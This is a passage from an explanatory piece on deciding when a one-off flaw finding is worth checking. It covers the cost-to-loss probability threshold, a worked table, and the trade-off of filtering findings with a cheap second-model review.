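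Discarding a finding because it rarely recurs makes sense when its chance of being true is below *c*/*L*:

| Cost of a check | Lowest chance worth checking, $10,000 loss | Lowest chance worth checking, $500 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | never worth checking |
| $50 | 0.5% | 10% |
| $1 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A finding that appears in only one run and has a 5% chance of being true is worth a $50 check if missing a real problem would lose $10,000, but not if it would lose $500. For a given loss, the minimum probability that justifies a check is proportional to the check's cost, so if checking becomes 50 times cheaper, findings that are 50 times less likely to be true become worth checking. Finding flaws is already cheap. Galea Curmi and Wilde estimate that it costs between one cent and $2.90 per confirmed security flaw, depending on the model, excluding independent review and demonstrations.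 Human review is still expensive. Maaz and colleagues needed an average of an hour of expert time for each serious bug they considered reporting.

A cheap check that sometimes rejects true findings can cost more than it saves. Suppose a $1 review by a second model rejects 70% of false findings and 10% of true ones. About 33 of the 100 one-off findings survive, so the total cost of checking, including the review, falls from $5,000 to about $1,750. But the review also loses half a true finding on average, which costs $5,000 if each is worth $10,000. The rejected findings still have about a 0.7% chance of being true, above the 0.5% threshold, so it is better to check them last than to discard them. If each true finding were worth only $2,000, the review would lose $1,000 to save $3,250, and discarding the rejected findings would be better.
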